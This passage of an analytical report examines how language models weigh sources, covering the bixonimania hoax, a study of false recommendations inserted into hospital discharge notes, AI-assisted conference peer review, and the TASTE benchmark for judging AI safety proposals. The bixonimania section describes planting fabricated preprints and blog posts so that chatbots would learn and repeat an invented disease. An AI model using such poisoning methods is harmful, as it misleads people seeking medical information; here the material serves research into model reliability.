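| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

Developers normally stop collecting training text months before they release a model, so a word that first appeared online in mid-March 2024 is unlikely to have been in the training text of a chatbot available that April. Perplexity probably also found its figure of 1 in 90,000 by searching, since that figure appears in the first preprint's abstract.

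Some chatbots may have made up plausible answers about bixonimania without having encountered the word in training or search, especially since some of the questions already mentioned blue light. Conversations in which the chatbot introduced the word itself are better evidence, because the word was new and the chatbot must have picked it up from the planted texts or from something that repeated them.

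Training could have contributed to the later answers, because developers had time to collect the preprints for newer models. Asking the same model with web search switched off would help distinguish the effect of training from that of search. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine describes such a test, so the source of the later answers remains unknown.

A chatbot that searched may have retrieved the whole preprint and failed to account for the admissions, or it may have retrieved only the abstract. If a model instead learned about the disease in training, the developer's filters had let the preprint through, which would not be surprising because such filters don't check facts.

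False claims found through web search also need a different remedy from those learned in training. The server withdrew *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content" in a notice that a chatbot can find by searching the web. If a model learned the claim in training, the developer must retrain or edit the model to remove it, although a search may still correct the model's answer.

Several chatbots gave corrected answers after *Nature*'s report. This is weak evidence that they had become better at judging sources, because a search for bixonimania now finds articles explaining the hoax. Testing their judgment again would require a different invented disease. People were also slow to correct the record. The second preprint stayed online for 23 months, and according to the newsletter aicentral, *Cureus* retracted its article only after an inquiry from *Nature*.

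### Academic form without a famous name

The bixonimania preprints looked like research, with abstracts, methods, p-values and references, and they appeared on a server among genuine papers. But nobody had heard of the author or the university, so neither had a reputation for a model to defer to. The case is therefore not an example of prestige bias.

Osmanovic Thunström did use status cues in a weaker sense, choosing a university and a named researcher because she expected AI systems to give them more weight than a company. A model can favour universities in general without favouring any particular one.

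However, the case doesn't show that academic form was necessary, since the blog posts alone might have been enough. Osmanovic Thunström found that the chatbots had picked up the blog posts too, and the first of these appeared almost six weeks before the first preprint.

A controlled version would use several equally plausible invented diseases, each randomly assigned to one kind of publication: blog posts, preprints from an unknown university, or preprints from a university that is famous within the experiment, perhaps because other planted pages praise it. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of academic form, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of prestige.

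### False advice in discharge notes

Mahmud Omar and colleagues compared kinds of documents on a much larger scale in a 2026 study for *The Lancet Digital Health*. They tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts, or about 170,000 per model. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes the three kinds of text they used:

- real hospital discharge notes, to which the researchers added one false recommendation
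- common health myths from the discussion site Reddit
- 300 short clinical cases that physicians wrote and checked

One altered note included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary medical guidance.

HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports that researchers presented each prompt once in neutral wording and ten times with a named fallacy, such as circular reasoning or a slippery slope. They recorded whether the model accepted the false claim and whether it pointed out the faulty reasoning.

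With neutral wording, the models accepted about 46 percent of the false recommendations in discharge notes and about 9 percent of the false claims from social media. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) and Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* both describe the result as greater trust in doctors or other authoritative sources.

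The fallacies are a more direct test of authority, because the false claim stayed the same while the argument around it changed. Adding a statement that a senior clinician agreed with the claim raised acceptance slightly, while most of the other fallacies lowered it.

The senior clinician's endorsement had a much smaller effect than the physician's did in the experiment with medical exam questions, possibly because a discharge note already comes from a doctor and a second doctor's agreement adds little. If so, the endorsement should have had more effect on the claims from Reddit, but an average across all the texts would not show this difference.

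The other fallacies may have backfired because they resemble the way people argue for health myths online. A model that has often seen such arguments alongside false claims could reasonably treat them as a sign that a claim is false. The fallacies may also have drawn attention to the false claim, which appeared in the neutral version of a discharge note as one routine instruction among many.

### Different documents, different claims

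The gap between 46 and 9 percent is weaker evidence about the effect of form, because the notes contained newly invented false claims and the Reddit posts contained common myths. Training data probably includes many pages debunking common myths, but few or none about an invented instruction for a particular patient. Particle News wrongly describes the two figures as acceptance rates for the same misinformation in clinical and casual language.

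Familiarity could in principle produce the whole gap. Suppose models accept 50 percent of unfamiliar false claims and 5 percent of well-known myths, wherever they appear:

| Type of document | Unfamiliar claims | Well-known myths | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge notes | 91% | 9% | 46% |
| Social media posts | 9% | 91% | 9% |

In this example, the form of the document has no effect. In reality it probably has some effect, since the training experiments found that models favour formal text even when its claims are no more plausible. But we can't tell how large the effect is from the two acceptance rates.

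Discharge notes are also longer than short posts. A note can contain dozens of correct statements around the false one, while a short post may contain little except the myth. Models often miss errors in long documents, as Alharbi found with research papers. When a model accepts bad advice in a note, the cause may therefore be the clinical style or the note's length.

A fairer comparison would put each false claim into both kinds of document. The cold milk advice would appear in a discharge note and in a Reddit post of the same length, and a myth from Reddit would also appear in a note. If models still accepted claims more often in the notes, the form of the document would be the likely cause. To separate the effect of clinical style from that of the source, a further test could rewrite the note in casual language but still attribute it to a hospital.

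### When a model should trust a patient's record

A model may be right to trust a discharge note more than an online post. Most notes are correct, and a model that disputed every unusual instruction would be of little use. A note can contain details about the patient that justify unusual advice, and the model may have no other information about the case.

Suppose that 1 in 200 recommendations in hospital notes is wrong, compared with half of those on a health forum. A model checks each recommendation, raising an alarm about 90 percent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, about 5 percent of the right ones. The chance that a recommendation is wrong after an alarm is then:

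Hospital note: (0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05) = 0.08

Health forum: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

If the same check flags advice from a forum and advice from a hospital note, the forum's advice is almost certainly wrong, while the hospital's is probably right. To be correct as often as possible, a model should therefore accept more claims from hospital notes, including more false ones.

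This defence has limits, because an 8 percent chance that advice is wrong is high if following it could harm a patient with internal bleeding. The model could still refer the question to a clinician. The defence also assumes that the model checked the advice and gave the note the benefit of the doubt, but a model that only repeated the note would get the same score in the study.

Whether a model has accepted a claim also depends on the task. If a user asks for a summary of a discharge note, "the hospital advised the patient to drink cold milk" accurately reports the note, but "Drink cold milk to treat the bleeding" endorses the advice. A good summary would report what the note says and add that the recommendation looks wrong.

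All of the study's prompts contained misinformation, so the acceptance rates can't show how well models distinguish good advice from bad. A useful measure would be:

discrimination = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted

Suppose one model accepts 95 percent of true recommendations and 46 percent of false ones, while another accepts 40 percent of true ones and 9 percent of false ones. The second looks safer in a test that includes only false claims, but it is worse at telling true from false, with a gap of 31 points between its two acceptance rates compared with 49 for the first. Adding unaltered discharge notes to the test would reveal this difference.

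### Model size and medical training

Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, but with enough exceptions that size alone could not predict a model's score. Differences in post-training may explain some of the exceptions. According to a commentary republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least susceptible model. Models with extra medical training did worse than general-purpose ones.

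The result for medical models is surprising if the main problem is missing knowledge. Medical training may teach models to trust clinical text, because the clinical statements in textbooks, exam questions and patient records are nearly always correct. A model can do well on this material by assuming it is true, and may get little practice at rejecting false statements. Extra training can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. Alternatively, the medical models may have started from weaker general models. To find the cause, researchers would need to test the same model before and after medical training.

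GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these acceptance rates may not apply to current models. Omar suggests that hospitals and developers use the study's dataset to check whether the rate falls with each new generation of models. In October 2026, Mount Sinai announced another study, which found that safety prompts can help models make safer clinical choices. Any test of such prompts should include both correct and false advice.

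## AI assistance in conference review and in judging AI safety research

Machine learning conferences now use language models to help review submissions, usually with the authors' names hidden. Prestige should influence these reviews less than it influences assessments of preprints, grant applications and internal company research reports, where the names are usually visible. AI safety research needs separate treatment because much of it appears in preprints and on blogs, and because some developers hope that models will help judge which projects are worth doing.

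### What the model sees at three conferences

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet commented on reviews but did not review the papers itself. The model read a paper and one of its reviews, without the reviewer's scores, and told the reviewer if a comment was vague or unprofessional, or if the paper already answered one of the reviewer's questions. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could read the model's comments, which played no part in acceptance decisions.

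Reviewers updated 26.6 percent of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4 percent of the 22,364 in the control group. This comparison may overstate the effect, because the model gave no feedback on reviews that were already well written. Among all 22,467 reviews that the researchers had randomly selected for feedback, the update rate was at least 22 percent, still 13 points above the control group.

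Prestige could have affected this feedback only indirectly. A model that recognised a famous author's work might more readily tell a reviewer that the paper already answers an objection. Reviewers in the feedback group were also more likely to change their scores after the authors replied, so such a bias could have affected the scores. Thakkar and colleagues used no information about authors' identities, so they could not test for it. ICLR could test for it by checking whether feedback changed the scores of well-known and unknown authors' papers by different amounts.

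The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave models a larger role for its 2026 meeting, when a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a full review of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished in less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI review was clearly labelled and gave no score or recommendation, but senior committee members could use it when deciding which papers went on to the second round.

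The system received papers without authors' names, although a few revealed them through acknowledgements or links to websites. A second model checked the finished reviews for bias, such as judgements based on gender or geography. It read only the reviews, so it could catch only openly expressed bias, but models in earlier experiments often responded to status without mentioning it.

The system's instructions also included a status cue. To judge a paper's originality, the system searched the web for related work, with instructions to use publications from top-tier venues and disregard preprints. This did not directly favour famous authors, but it affected whose earlier work counted. If an obscure group had already posted the same idea as a preprint, the system was supposed to ignore it, so the submission could look more original than it was. But the rule also kept out unreviewed claims like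 those about bixonimania, and it may have stopped the system from finding a submission's own preprint with the authors' names on it.

In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Only 13.8 percent of responses from reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. Biswas and colleagues do not report whether the system treated papers from prestigious institutions differently.

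The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) took a more cautious approach in 2026, letting reviewers and authors choose between two policies. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review, but not to summarise the paper or assess its strengths and weaknesses. ICML also barred area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, from using generative AI in that work.

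The organisers chose two policies because researchers disagreed. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that, in a survey only 74 past reviewers answered, about 40 percent strongly preferred the ban and about 30 percent strongly preferred the permissive policy.

Some reviewers broke the ban after agreeing to it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, found 795 reviews that broke it, about 1 percent of the total, written by 506 people. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the ban. The true number of violations is probably higher, because their method may have caught only the most careless cases.

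Prestige can still influence a review under Policy B. A reviewer can ask a model for related papers, and status cues influence which papers models recommend. A reviewer who relies on these recommendations may compare the submission mainly with famous work.

ICML's rules allow the organisers to assign some reviewers to a policy at random and compare their scores. The organisers could use the same data to test whether reviewers who may use a model score papers from famous institutions higher than other reviewers do, but their published plan doesn't mention such a test. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* will also compare ways of using a model, with all identities replaced by random strings. This protects the participants, but it means the data can't show whether an author's prestige affected the reviews.

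### When the names are visible

Blinded review covers only a small part of the research that people might ask a model to assess. Preprints normally list authors and institutions on the first page, so a user who uploads one to a chatbot usually supplies the status cues too. Internal research reports may also show who wrote them, and a model with access to other company documents could look up the authors' seniority. The audits that changed authors' names are a better guide to these cases than the conference programmes are.

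Grant applications are harder to anonymise because funders often want to know whether the applicants can carry out their plan. The applicants' record is relevant to that, but it should not make a flawed method look sound. A funder could first have a model assess the plan without names, then add the applicants' record and note how the assessment changes.

### How a small bonus affects acceptance

Even a small bonus can matter when many papers are close to the cut-off. Suppose a conference accepts the top 25 percent of papers and scores follow a normal distribution. The cut-off is then 0.674 standard deviations above the average. If a model adds 0.1 standard deviations to the scores of an otherwise average group, its acceptance rate becomes:

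P(Z > 0.674 − 0.1) = P(Z > 0.574) = about 28%

Here Z is a paper's score before the bonus, measured in standard deviations from the average. If the conference has 20,000 submissions and 2,000 come from the favoured group, that group will have about 560 papers accepted instead of 500. Since the number of places is fixed, about 60 papers by other authors will lose theirs.

Even the large survey by Nielsen and colleagues could not rule out a bias slightly smaller than this, and a bias of that size could still change dozens of decisions at a large conference.

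The relative advantage is greater when selection is stricter. If only the top 1 percent of papers receive an award, the same bonus raises the favoured group's chance to 1.3 percent, an increase of almost a third. These figures assume that the whole bonus reaches the final score. At AAAI the model gave no scores, so any bias could have affected decisions only through the people who read its reviews.

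### Why using one model everywhere is risky

When several people review a paper, their biases can partly cancel. Suppose a famous university affiliation changes four reviewers' scores by +0.3, +0.1, 0 and −0.2 points. The paper's average score rises by only 0.05. If all four instead rely on the same model, which adds 0.1 to each score, the average rises by 0.1 however many reviewers there are.

The same applies to errors that have nothing to do with prestige. If n reviewers make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is ρ, then:

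variance of the average error = σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

Averaging four reviewers' scores cuts the variance by three-quarters if their errors are independent, and not at all if their errors are identical. Alemohammad and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.65 between different models' citation choices. If reviewers' errors were that correlated, averaging would cut the variance by only about a quarter. Shared citation preferences aren't necessarily errors, but the finding suggests that using models from several companies might not help much.

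Adding reviewers does not cancel a bias that they share. In the finance experiment, for example, Vernon Smith's name probably influenced most reviewers in the same direction.

Variation between human reviewers also gives authors a second chance. If three conferences each have an independent 50 percent chance of rejecting a good paper, the chance that all three reject it is 12.5 percent. If the same model decides at all three and always gives the same verdict, that chance is 50 percent.

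A single model does have the advantage that organisers can measure its bias and correct it for every paper at once, which they could not do for the more than 28,000 people on AAAI's 2026 committees.

### Can models judge AI safety research?

AI safety researchers often choose between projects long before anyone can test whether the results will matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict experienced researchers' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

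The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored one proposal at least 2 points above the other and felt strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. The remaining models scored between about 41 and 59 percent, no better than chance.

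The benchmark is too small to rank the models reliably. A model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of attempts, and even Fable 5 scored barely above that range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 41 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

The schedule also allowed the researchers only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

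#### How prestige could enter the labels

A model wrote all the proposals, and the screen on which researchers rated them named no author or laboratory. TASTE therefore can't show whether a famous name changes a model's judgement of safety research. Prestige could still have influenced the researchers' scores in other ways, but the study did not test this, so what follows is inference.

The scoring guide is one possible source of bias. It described a 5 as an idea at the level of a mentor in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and one that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. This may just have given the researchers a familiar example of high quality, but it may also have encouraged them to reward ideas that resemble Anthropic's existing work.

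The choice of proposals could have had a similar effect. The pipeline began with 93 proposals by people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and it treated similarity to those as a sign of quality when selecting model-written proposals. Good ideas unlike anything at these organisations were therefore less likely to reach the researchers. The proposals could also mention well-known work. One recommended a method from a paper by Greenblatt and colleagues, which readers in the field would probably recognise.

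The labels also came from a small group. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and all ten came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the research centre Constellation. After discussion, confident preferences agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion 68 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for all preferences before discussion. This suggests the discussions did more than make one partner defer to the other. But agreement within a small community could reflect shared ideas about which research is prestigious as well as shared knowledge of what works.

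A model trained on such labels might learn the community's habits instead of its reasons. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of individual researchers' ratings, the models often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher liked. To test whether prestige has a similar influence, Baig and colleagues could randomly attach invented laboratory names to the same proposals and ask a new group of researchers to score them.

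Other labels reflect prestige more directly. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure models' research taste, asked them to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. Because of the Matthew effect, a famous author's paper should gain citations faster than an equally good paper by someone unknown. A model that learned to predict citation speed well would partly have learned to predict fame. The benchmark's creators suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of research taste.

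### What each remedy can reach

Removing names is the simplest remedy, and it works better than asking a model to ignore them. TASTE found a similar effect with a different distraction. Its scoring guide told people and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway when they compared two proposals written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the average accuracy of five models on these comparisons rose by 17 points, although there were only 18 comparisons.

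However, removing authors' names from a paper leaves other clues, such as writing style, topic and links to a project's website, and models can sometimes still identify the author. Removing names also doesn't affect which earlier work a model treats as important.

Where names can't be removed, an organisation can regularly audit its system by swapping famous and unknown names, and repeating some reviews unchanged to measure random variation. If repeated scores for the same paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the organisation would need about 400 papers, each reviewed once with a famous name and once with an unknown one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average name effect of 0.1 points. At AAAI's rate of less than $1 per review, these 800 reviews would cost under $800.

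The organisation would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions. A system that gives no scores, like AAAI's, would need another measure, such as how many serious weaknesses each review lists.

Checking a claim directly reduces the need to rely on reputation. If a computer has verified a proof, the author's reputation adds almost no reason to believe it. AAAI's system could run code to check calculations, and Biswas and colleagues tested it on 783 errors that a model had planted in published papers.

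| Type of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and main argument | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Experiments and evidence | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance and related work | 26% | 45% |

The system was best at finding errors in correctness and experiments, and worst on significance. Reviewers have the least to check when they judge significance, so that is where they have most reason to rely on prestige. The published results don't include the system's false alarm rate.

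Researchers can also check some AI safety research by measurement. Anthropic has built automated researchers that try to fix one known failure in a model at a time, and benchmarks test whether each fix works. The result does not depend on who proposed the fix. But this approach only works for failures that researchers can already measure. Many of the proposals safety researchers must choose between concern risks from future systems, for which no such test exists yet.
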